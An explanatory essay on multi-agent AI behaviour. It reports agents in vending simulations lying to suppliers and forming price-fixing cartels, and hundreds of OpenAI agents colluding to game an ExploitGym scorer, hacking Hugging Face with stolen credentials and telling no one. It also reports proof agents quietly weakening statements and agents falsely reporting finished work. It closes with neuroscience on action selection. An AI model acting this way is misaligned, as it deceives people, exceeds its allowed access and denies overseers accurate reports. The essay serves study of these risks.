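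### Lying and cartels in a vending-machine business

Anthropic has removed training that it suspected of causing harm. The evidence comes from simulations by the testing company Andon Labs. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

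According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also deceived others and fixed prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had "inadvertently contributed" to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which made much less money in Vending-Bench 2.

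| Final balance | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% under an agreement with its rivals. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they broke such agreements. Andon Labs found no deception or attempts to gain power over competitors, but the Cooperative AI Foundation overstates the improvement when it writes that the bad behaviour in the Arena disappeared with the training.

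Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high. This fits Anthropic's account, because training a model to resist hostile agents should make it warier of scams. The fall in profits is weaker evidence, since Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did worse partly because it forgot more. At maximum effort, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to summarise its history more than twice as often.

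Removing a suspected cause and seeing the behaviour change is better evidence than OpenAI has for its explanation. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in more than this training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Isolating it would require comparing two versions of Opus 4.8, one with the old training and one without.

Later models also complicate the account. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive bargaining returned, including an invented offer from a rival distributor. NeuronFeed reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was working on new training intended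 to improve business skills without the dishonesty. That training may have had the same side effect, or the dishonesty may have another source.

The evidence that training is a cause is stronger for lying than for forming cartels. Given the same instruction to maximise its balance, GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, so the instruction alone doesn't force a model to lie. But GPT-5.5 also joined cartels, and the agents in Anthropic's pricing game colluded too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later Arena test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Models from different companies seem to collude readily when they have a profit target and a way to talk to each other.

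Even where Opus 4.8 behaved better, its motives may not have improved. When it refused to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment in its reasoning, and it often recognised that it was in a simulation. The older Sonnet 4.5 had more often refused on ethical grounds. A model that is honest mainly to avoid punishment might behave differently as a subagent whose work nobody checks. Neither version of Vending-Bench tests that setting.

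## Observations of large agent teams at work

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents formed a team that nobody had asked for and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Observing a real case like this can reveal behaviour that no experimenter thought to test, but nobody can rerun the events with one condition changed.

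### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken this way, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant them to work in isolation. It gave some of them enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual filters against hacking switched off.

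All the agents fetched software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of one another there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

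These agents started with separate tasks, but within a day they had built something close to a composite system, with coordinators that assigned work, specialists that did it, and agents that audited the results.

### How a coordinator arose

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that the work could continue. The new agent called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI removed part of the name) and began dividing up the group's projects, partly because it saw too many agents duplicating work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

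Nobody had appointed this coordinator. Its influence seems to have come from having time, the founder's notes and a plan. That influence was limited, and the attack on Hugging Face had other leaders, including an agent that gained deep access to the company's servers and soon began assigning its peers to different parts of the work. PHASEONE[big] also assigned some work, but it appeared to lose interest when those assignments produced nothing useful for its projects.

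Agents with impossible tasks were all trying to get a passing score they couldn't earn honestly. A trick that worked for one would probably work for the others, so an agent lost very little by sharing it. In Anthropic's migration experiment, by contrast, only one of the three programs could remain, and the agents worked against each other.

The group's main projects rested on a mistaken belief. Within hours, agents had found answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second check would disqualify them, so they spent the following days looking for ways around it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The agents couldn't correct the belief by talking to one another because none of them had seen how the scoring worked.

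### Why agents joined the attack

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
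|---|---|
| Learning how the test was scored | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or equipment that the group could share | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack served an objective they already had. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, which is some evidence against OpenAI's view that training as subagents had taught them to defer. The evidence is weak because a model trained to go along with its peers might not mention this in its reasoning.

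Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Vaid's agents had likewise copied a teammate's shortcut against their instructions, though the stakes were much lower. A few agents declined to take part in some or all of the attack. One judged the activity malicious and did not join, while another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines.

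Every agent's instructions included the limit on how to solve the task, and the agents discussed it at length, so it was not a dropped constraint. The agents were colluding, although nobody had told them to form a coalition.

### Risking one's own task for the group

The group could answer some of its questions only through experiments that might ruin the experimenter's own task. PHASEONE[big] assigned several long-running agents to recruit volunteers from among agents whose budgets were nearly used up. In one early trial, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report back. It never did, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

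Agents often described such experiments as altruistic, but many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have, and so had little to lose. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated because it would lose any chance of success by volunteering. After others urged it on, it decided its chances were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another volunteer promised to run an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and appears to have run it after a recruiter appealed to its commitment.

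By contrast, the agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own trial minutes before submitting its work. It estimated that the trial had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task.

These cases come closest to goal conflict within the group, because an agent sometimes couldn't both protect its own score and give the others the information they wanted. The agents settled these cases by argument. Outside these experiments, Wijk and colleagues saw many agents share discoveries that brought them no benefit, and didn't see agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. But an agent stuck on an impossible task had little else to do with its remaining budget, so helping may have required little sacrifice.

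### Holds, vetoes and collisions

The agents soon shared enough files and accounts to get in one another's way. They developed rules that let an agent own a resource, put a hold on changes to it, or veto a plan. In one case, only agent B was allowed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D.

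The rules worked less well when agents were in a hurry. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a hold. It suspected a reckless or hostile peer, but planned only to restore the right version and post a veto. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody had intended. At least 19 agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, but one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

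Most of these collisions were miscoordination, since the agents didn't know what the others were about to do. The agents improved their methods quickly, though unevenly. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes to cope with the crowded board. Nobody ever wrote to the first mailbox, but other agents copied the second.

At least once, a veto protected somebody outside the group. An agent with access to a stranger's email account asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected went by 38148C, the name of the agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials and then the first way into Hugging Face's servers. It could apparently recognise one method of gaining access as wrong while leading the group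 in another.

### Nobody told OpenAI

A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity elsewhere, but none did. One decided that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task, which might be an example of diffusion of responsibility. Others noted that they had no user to tell but didn't look for another way to report. Some treated the message board as the authority and reported there instead, including one that saw a private key in a log and asked the board for urgent containment.

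It's hard to tell how much of this silence came from loyalty to the group, since the agents had no obvious way to reach a person. Repeating the test with a clearly labelled channel for reporting problems would help separate the two explanations.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Conflict among the agents did not end the attack, so it is unknown how long they would have kept cooperating.

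### What six days of investigation could cover

One model had been chosen for its persistence and had days to work on tasks that were often impossible, and the public model used alongside it lacked some of its normal safeguards. Ordinary coding agents seldom face all these conditions at once, though they do encounter tests that no correct program can pass.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions agreed with the company. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, the message boards that OpenAI says agents had been using in training since May, or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. It also wrote a separate report, which they did not check or see before publication. They took no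 payment, but they acknowledge making some drafting and redaction decisions partly because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts came from searches for agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion. They therefore show what agents did once they had found one another, but can't be used to measure how often an agent with an impossible task looks for others. If "tens of thousands" is right, OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them.

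GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It may have made the group seem better coordinated or better intentioned than it was. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that agents had falsified as experiments. The counts of messages and the identities of their senders are more certain than the counts of agents' reasons for acting.

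### Dozens of agents on one proof

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the programming language Lean also worked for days with little human direction. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on much earlier mathematics. In Lean, a computer checks every step, so the agents had to write out everything that Wiles could assume his readers knew.

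The agents' first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, they made some early progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively, although they had the same goal throughout. They recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University. Its builders describe it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). Agents could split a hard statement into easier ones, see which unproved statements were ready for work, and search plain-language descriptions for results they could reuse. The platform stored each statement and its proof in separate files so that many agents could work without editing the same text.

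People gave only occasional instructions about priorities, such as asking for one of the main supporting theorems soon. The proof took 11 days in August 2026. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the finished proof, excluding routine code.

The 1,000-agent run that Martin and colleagues reported in November did without Prove2Me and relied on an ordinary database.

| | August run | Later run |
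|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text produced by the model | About 6 billion tokens | One-third as much |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |
| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The later team also had a newer model, and its instructions included 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 results that the first team had already proved. Because of these advantages, the comparison can't show how much the extra agents helped. Still, the later team's work shows that a team of this size can stay organised with general-purpose tools and a simple hierarchy, at least on work that divides well.

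Some obstacles to larger teams were unrelated to the agents' goals. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because they used up its memory, disk space or processing capacity. Martin and colleagues solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

### What the proof checker guarantees

Lean lets agents combine their work without trusting one another. If one agent proves statement A, another proves that A implies B, and Lean accepts both proofs, then B is true, whatever either agent knew or intended. An agent that tries to use a theorem nobody has proved, or that misstates another agent's theorem when using it, gets an error. In the bookshop example, the button and server code might each pass their own tests even though they don't match.

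The checker still can't determine whether an agent has proved the statement the team needs. This caused trouble in a larger project, described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) by Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics. Over 24 days in October, its staff directed dozens of agents in translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Groups describe symmetries, and the classification lists the basic ones from which all finite groups are built. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

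*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the technology outlet 机器之心, recounts that early in the project, agents that were supposed to prove a statement often added an assumption and proved an easier one. An agent asked to show that A implies B might show that A and C together imply B. Lean accepts this because it is true, but the team then needs C, which nobody has proved, for B and for every result that depends on B. Lean would have exposed the missing C when the agents tried to assemble the final theorem, which allows no extra assumptions. By then, other agents could have built a great deal on the weaker result. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines.

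An agent that adds an assumption can produce a proof that Lean accepts but the team cannot use. Both Fermat and the classification therefore also needed a check on the statements themselves. For Fermat, Anthropic ran a program that compared the final theorem with the version in Lean's standard mathematical library. For the intermediate steps, a team needs someone to review each statement before others start building on it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed their system, LeanMarathon, around this problem. Agents first challenge the statements until they are stable, and then other agents prove them, starting with those that depend on no others. The researchers write that without such controls, statements drift, and a repair in one place can corrupt distant work.

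### When everyone is busy and little gets finished

Axiom's agents began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. They claimed tasks through a public-style list of open issues. Some agents broke theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, or reviewed statements and merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could ask another agent to prove it. Human mathematicians dealt with the hardest obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

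On 13 October, dozens of agents produced code all day, but the team completed only one milestone task. According to 机器之心, the remaining tasks were too large and contained many hidden smaller problems, and the agents couldn't judge how much of the important work remained. Axiom divided the tasks further and required agents to explain how their small proofs would combine into the result the project needed. Like the rule against extra assumptions, this requirement makes each agent responsible for how its piece fits into the whole.

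The sources the agents worked from were also sometimes wrong. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter, where agents found a counterexample to a step that later work had relied on. Two group theorists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, advised on a different route, and the agents then proved a new theorem to fill the gap. Reviewers who trusted the literature would have passed the faulty step, however many of them agreed, but Lean required a proof of it.

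韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that another team working on the same classification, at Tsinghua University, limited how often parallel agents interfere with each other. Its system, FormaTheoria, runs independent tasks at the same time but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. It pauses to ask a person when something looks doubtful, and it records failed approaches so that later agents don't repeat them. The system ran 4.2 times as fast as running everything in sequence. One theorem it proved involved 30,298 mathematical statements and definitions, with chains of dependence up to 458 steps long.

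### Two automatic judges, two kinds of behaviour

Like the proof teams, the ExploitGym agents expected a program to score their work, but they spent days trying to fool it, while the proof teams mostly wrote proofs. An automatic judge alone therefore doesn't explain why the proof teams kept working together.

One difference is that the theorems could be proved, while many of the ExploitGym tasks couldn't be solved as instructed. The agents in the proof projects could also run Lean after every step to check their work. The ExploitGym agents never saw the scoring, which made it possible for a false theory about it to spread to hundreds of them. Cheating is also much harder with Lean than with a test that looks only for a particular answer.

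Anthropic also restricted its 1,000 agents more tightly. They had no internet access, a classifier examined each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed what the team had done. The two groups also used models from different companies, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. An experiment could give the same model a mix of provable and unprovable statements and test whether the agents start attacking the checker when honest work stops producing proofs.

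### Cases that fewer people hear about

Incidents and record-breaking proofs reach the public because they are striking, so they provide little evidence of how often agents work well together. A company has more reason to announce a theorem than to report that a team of agents spent a weekend producing nothing. OpenAI had to explain an attack that another company could also see.

The AI Village gives a less selective view because its organisers, AI Digest, let the public watch the agents at work, even when they make no progress. It began in April 2025 with four agents that each had a computer and shared a group chat. They raised about $2,000 for charity in their first project. They then planned an event partly around a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist, though about two dozen people came. The agents had a common goal, but one false claim in the chat could take up the whole group's time.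 These were early models, and people watching could also talk to the agents, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what a current team would do without help.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, a shared chat, lasting memory and control of their own computers. Many of the researchers deliberately tried to cause trouble. The study describes eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information and passed unsafe habits to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the number they found is a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use. But the cases do show how easily an outsider can change an agent's local objective when the scaffold doesn't make clear whose instructions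 count. An orchestrator that relied on such an agent's reports would have no sign that the agent's objective had changed.

### Should agents write in parallel?

Engineers who build these systems have disagreed since June 2025 about whether to divide work among parallel agents at all. That month, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in a post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents who can't see one another's decisions will make incompatible ones. In its example, a developer asks for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent draws a background in the style of Super Mario, another makes a bird that doesn't match it, and a third agent has to combine the two. Cognition recommended using a single agent that sees the whole history.

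"How we built our multi-agent research system" reports that an orchestrator with parallel subagents did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks than a single agent running on the orchestrator's model. Part of this advantage may have come from using more tokens. The teams used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, and in a separate analysis of a web-search test, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic's early versions also coordinated poorly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question, or sent several to research the same thing because their instructions were vague.

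The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic was writing mainly about research, where subagents read different sources and send back summaries. It said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that such teams are poorly suited to work in which every agent needs the same context. Cognition did not object to a subagent that only answers a question while the main agent waits. Two agents can safely read the same file, but if both write to it, each may undo a decision that the other depends on.

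On the same day in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released products for managing teams of agents. Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start* (2026) observed that agents still needed a lot of human help to catch errors, and that no independent evaluation had confirmed the benefits of these tools.

In the proof projects, dozens of agents wrote in parallel and their work fitted together, which partly answers Cognition's objection. This worked because the decisions that one agent needed from another were written down as exact statements, and Lean rejected any proof that departed from them. The Flappy Bird agents had no such statement of what the background and the bird should look like. A developer could write one and have a program check parts of it, such as the size and colours of the images, but whether the two look right together would still be a matter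 of judgement.

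## How brains select one action from competing ones

An animal has many brain systems that can start a movement but only one body to move. A rat that is hungry, thirsty and within sight of a cat can't eat, drink and run away at the same time. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this the selection problem. It arises whenever two or more systems need the same limited resource at once. They propose that vertebrates solve it with the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain.

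### What a selector has to do

The brain first needs a measure of how urgent each behaviour is, which Redgrave and colleagues call its salience. Salience depends on both the body's state and the surroundings. A hungry rat should eat, for example, but it should stop at even a faint sign of a cat. To compare hunger with danger, the brain needs a common scale. It might use the pattern of firing in a group of cells to represent the action and their total activity to represent its urgency.

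The competition should also end decisively, so that the losing behaviours have no influence on the movement. But a selector that always picks the most urgent behaviour can switch back and forth. Suppose a rat's hunger stands at 50 and its thirst at 49, and each bite lowers hunger by 2. The rat would leave its food after one bite, take a sip, and return. If the current behaviour gets a bonus of 10, the rat takes six bites before it drinks. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the brain produces such a bonus through feedback that strengthens whichever behaviour is under way.

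Many actions don't compete, such as walking and chewing gum. Others combine badly even though they use different muscles, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. Redgrave and colleagues therefore expect selection at several levels, from the general aim (finding food) to the action (reaching) and the muscles that carry it out.

Competing systems in the brain could select one action by each inhibiting all the others. With n systems, this takes n(n − 1) connections, while a central selector needs only 2n, one to and one from each system. Ten systems would therefore need 90 connections without a central selector and 20 with one. Adding an eleventh system would take 20 more connections in the first design and 2 in the second. With three systems, both designs need six, so the difference matters only in a brain with many competing systems. Needing fewer connections is a reason a central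 selector might have evolved, but it isn't evidence that one did. Redgrave and colleagues accept that much of the brain's selection probably happens without a central selector.

### A brake that lifts for the winner

In one account, the basal ganglia control movement mainly by blocking it. The cells that carry signals out of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit movement areas in the thalamus and brainstem. When no action has won the competition, this inhibition holds them all back.

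Brain systems that can command an action send signals towards the movement areas, and branches of the same fibres carry copies to the striatum, the largest input structure of the basal ganglia. If one command is strong enough, striatal cells silence the output cells that were inhibiting the movement areas for that action, and the command gets through. Inhibition of the other actions stays the same or increases.

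The subthalamic nucleus, a second input structure, instead excites output cells across the basal ganglia and so strengthens the brake on many actions at once. Its signal arrives before the more selective signal from the striatum. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that this early signal briefly interrupts the current action so that another can replace it.

As an invented example of how the two inputs combine, suppose each action is under 10 units of inhibition and starts when inhibition falls below 3. A command that removes 8 units leaves 2, so the action starts. If the subthalamic nucleus first adds 4 units to every action, the same command leaves 6 and the action doesn't start. An action then starts only if its command grows strong enough to remove more than 11 units.

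Animal experiments support the idea of a brake. When researchers use a drug to silence output cells in a rat's basal ganglia, the rat seems unable to resist turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and biting it. It also never gets used to the touch. The rat can still coordinate its head and mouth well enough to catch a moving object, so the basal ganglia seem to permit this action without coordinating it. Rats can still eat, groom and defend themselves after losing most of the forebrain, including the cortex, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. Parkinson's disease also fits, because patients have trouble starting movements, as they would if the brake did not lift.

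These findings show that the basal ganglia can block and release actions, but they are weaker evidence that the basal ganglia also select the action, because damage to a gate controlled from elsewhere would cause similar problems. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001) later showed how the circuit could make the selection itself, with one pathway selecting an action and another regulating the first. The details are still disputed. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* (Girard, Lienard and colleagues, 2020) presents a model based on monkey anatomy and resting activity that selected actions even though its main pathways overlap heavily.

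### Slowing down for a hard choice

If the subthalamic nucleus acts as a brake, interfering with it should make people act too soon. *Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) tested this in people with Parkinson's disease. One group had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus for deep brain stimulation, which uses electrical pulses to ease movement problems. The researchers compared these patients' choices with the stimulator on and off. They also tested patients on and off dopamine medication, and healthy older people.

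Participants learned by trial and error which symbol in each of three pairs was more likely to be correct. The better symbol was correct 80% of the time in one pair, 70% in another and 60% in the third. The researchers then put the symbols in new pairs. Choosing between symbols that were correct 80% and 30% of the time is easy, but choosing between the 80% and 70% symbols is harder because participants had learned to choose both.

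People normally slowed down for hard choices, but patients sped up on them when the stimulator was on. If stimulation only made movement easier, it should have sped up easy choices just as much, so the result suggests that patients failed to hold back when two responses were both attractive. Medication did not have this effect but impaired patients' ability to learn from bad outcomes, so the two treatments seem to cause impulsive choices in different ways.

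Frank and colleagues propose that the subthalamic nucleus delays all new actions until the evidence favours one of them, whereas in the 1999 account it clears away an old action. The same broad suppression of actions could do both. The experiment can't show exactly how the nucleus does this, because electrical stimulation doesn't simply switch a structure off and can affect fibres that pass nearby.

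To slow down for hard choices, the brain also needs a signal that a choice is hard. Brown University (2011) describes follow-up work by Frank in which people tended to wait for more evidence during a hard choice when activity rose over the medial frontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus reversed this relationship.

### Measuring conflict

The anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial frontal cortex, already had a central role in an influential theory of how the brain detects conflict. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) pointed out that theories of self-control usually explained what control does but not what triggers it. A controller that is simply assumed to know when to step in is as hard to explain as the person it is part of. They proposed that the brain measures conflict between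 incompatible responses and increases control when conflict is high.

Their measure comes from the mathematics of neural networks. For two responses that inhibit each other equally, conflict is proportional to the product of their activations:

| Activation of response A | Activation of response B | Conflict (A × B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
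| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The second and third rows have the same total activation, but conflict is almost three times as high when the responses are evenly matched. The responses in the fourth row are also evenly matched, but neither is strong, so there is little conflict. With more than two responses, the measure adds up the products for every pair.

In the Stroop task, the best-known test of such conflict, people name the ink colour of a printed word. They respond more slowly when the word "red" appears in green ink, because they read the word automatically and it activates the wrong answer. Brain imaging studies repeatedly found more activity in the anterior cingulate on these incongruent trials than on congruent ones, where word and ink match.

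Botvinick and colleagues added one unit to a published model of the Stroop task, without changing the model's settings, to measure conflict between the possible answers. Conflict was highest on incongruent trials, as in the imaging studies. The model also predicted more conflict when people focus less on the ink color, and two imaging experiments supported this. In one, the anterior cingulate was more active on incongruent trials when such trials were rare and people were less prepared for them. In the other, people identified the central letter in a row, and the anterior cingulate responded more strongly to mismatched rows, such as SSHSS, when the previous row had matched.

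The theory also covers tasks with no wrong answer. When people think of a verb to go with a noun, many responses compete. The anterior cingulate is more active when someone says "hear" for "bell" than when they say the more obvious "ring". The extra activity became undetectable after people rehearsed their answers to a list of nouns, but it came back with a new list.

Errors also produce conflict, because people who answer too quickly often keep processing the letters and activate the correct response a moment later. A characteristic brain signal, probably from the anterior cingulate, appears at about the time the two responses overlap. It did not appear when people had to wait two seconds before answering, when any competition had probably ended. Its absence is hard to explain if the signal simply marks a wrong answer.

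### Control or repetition?

Conflict on one trial also seems to change behaviour on the next. People are less distracted by the wrong letters just after a mismatched row than after a matching one. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* notes that researchers have replicated this many times, in several kinds of task. Botvinick and colleagues explained it as a feedback loop, in which conflict strengthens attention to the central letter, which in turn reduces conflict. Their model reproduced the pattern when they added this loop.

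*Conflict adaptation effects in the absence of executive control* (Mayr, Awh and Laurey, 2003) proposed a simpler cause. Suppose people see a row of three arrows and report the direction of the middle one, which either matches the outer two or doesn't. When two matching rows or two mismatched rows appear one after the other, the second either repeats the first exactly or reverses every arrow. When a mismatched row follows a matching one, some arrows change and others stay the same. People are slow when a display partly repeats, because what they remember from the last trial activates part of the wrong response. This could make mismatched rows harder after a matching row, even without any change in attention.

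Learning which words and colours go together can have a similar effect. In a Stroop task with four colours and equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials, the word "red" appears in red ink half the time and in each other colour a sixth of the time. People can therefore get faster at congruent trials by learning which colour each word usually appears in.

Ullsperger, Bylsma and Botvinick (2005) replied in *The conflict adaptation effect* that the adjustment is "not just priming". Later experiments controlled for both explanations, for example by alternating between two tasks with different stimuli and response keys. Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues (2025) combined 311 experiments on the question in *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect*. The table gives the average size of the adjustment relative to how much it varies between people.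 On this scale, 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.

| Type of experiment | Experiments | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Included repetitions | 55 | 1.28 |
| Controlled for repetition and learned pairings | 99 | 0.95 |
| Two tasks, measured within the same task | 11 | 1.54 |
| Two tasks, measured from one to the other | 19 | 0.28 |

Repetition therefore seems to explain part of the effect but not most of it. Lee and colleagues found some signs of publication bias, though their usual correction did not change the estimate. The last two rows show that conflict in one task makes people much more careful in that task but only slightly more careful in another. Most of the adjustment therefore appears to be specific to the task, which is a problem for any theory with a single, general controller.

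### Patients with damage to the monitor

Imaging can show that the anterior cingulate is active during conflict but not that people need it to deal with conflict. Researchers test that by studying patients with damage to the area, and the results have been mixed. Among 15 patients whose surgeons had deliberately damaged the anterior cingulate on both sides, those with larger lesions did worse on the Stroop task. Another study compared 16 patients who had damage there with 15 who did not and found no significant difference.

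*Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, of 176 patients with localised brain damage. Poor Stroop performance was associated with damage to the side of the left frontal lobe, but not with damage to the anterior cingulate. Adding information about the anterior cingulate to a statistical model of the patients' scores also made the model worse. The study could have missed an effect if too few patients had damage in the relevant area, but the same method did link the anterior cingulate to another task, listing words beginning with S.

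This is strong evidence that people can do the Stroop task without an intact anterior cingulate. It is weaker evidence against conflict monitoring, because the researchers measured overall performance, not adjustment from one trial to the next. Cipolotti and colleagues argue that losing the monitor should lower overall performance too, but someone who has just been told to ignore the words might keep doing so without much help from a monitor.

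Few patient studies have measured the adjustment itself. In 2012, Sheth and colleagues reported that patients stopped adjusting to difficulty after surgeons damaged part of the cingulate to treat psychiatric illness. These patients had already done the task once before their surgery. In *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015) tested people before and after a dummy treatment and concluded that practice could account for the change. The anterior cingulate clearly responds to conflict, but it is uncertain whether people need that response to control their behaviour.

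### Selection without a selector

In 2007, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek published the affordance competition hypothesis, which challenges the idea that a decision happens in one place. In psychology, an affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a cup. Cisek proposes that the brain starts preparing several available actions in parallel before it has chosen one, and that these actions compete while it prepares them.

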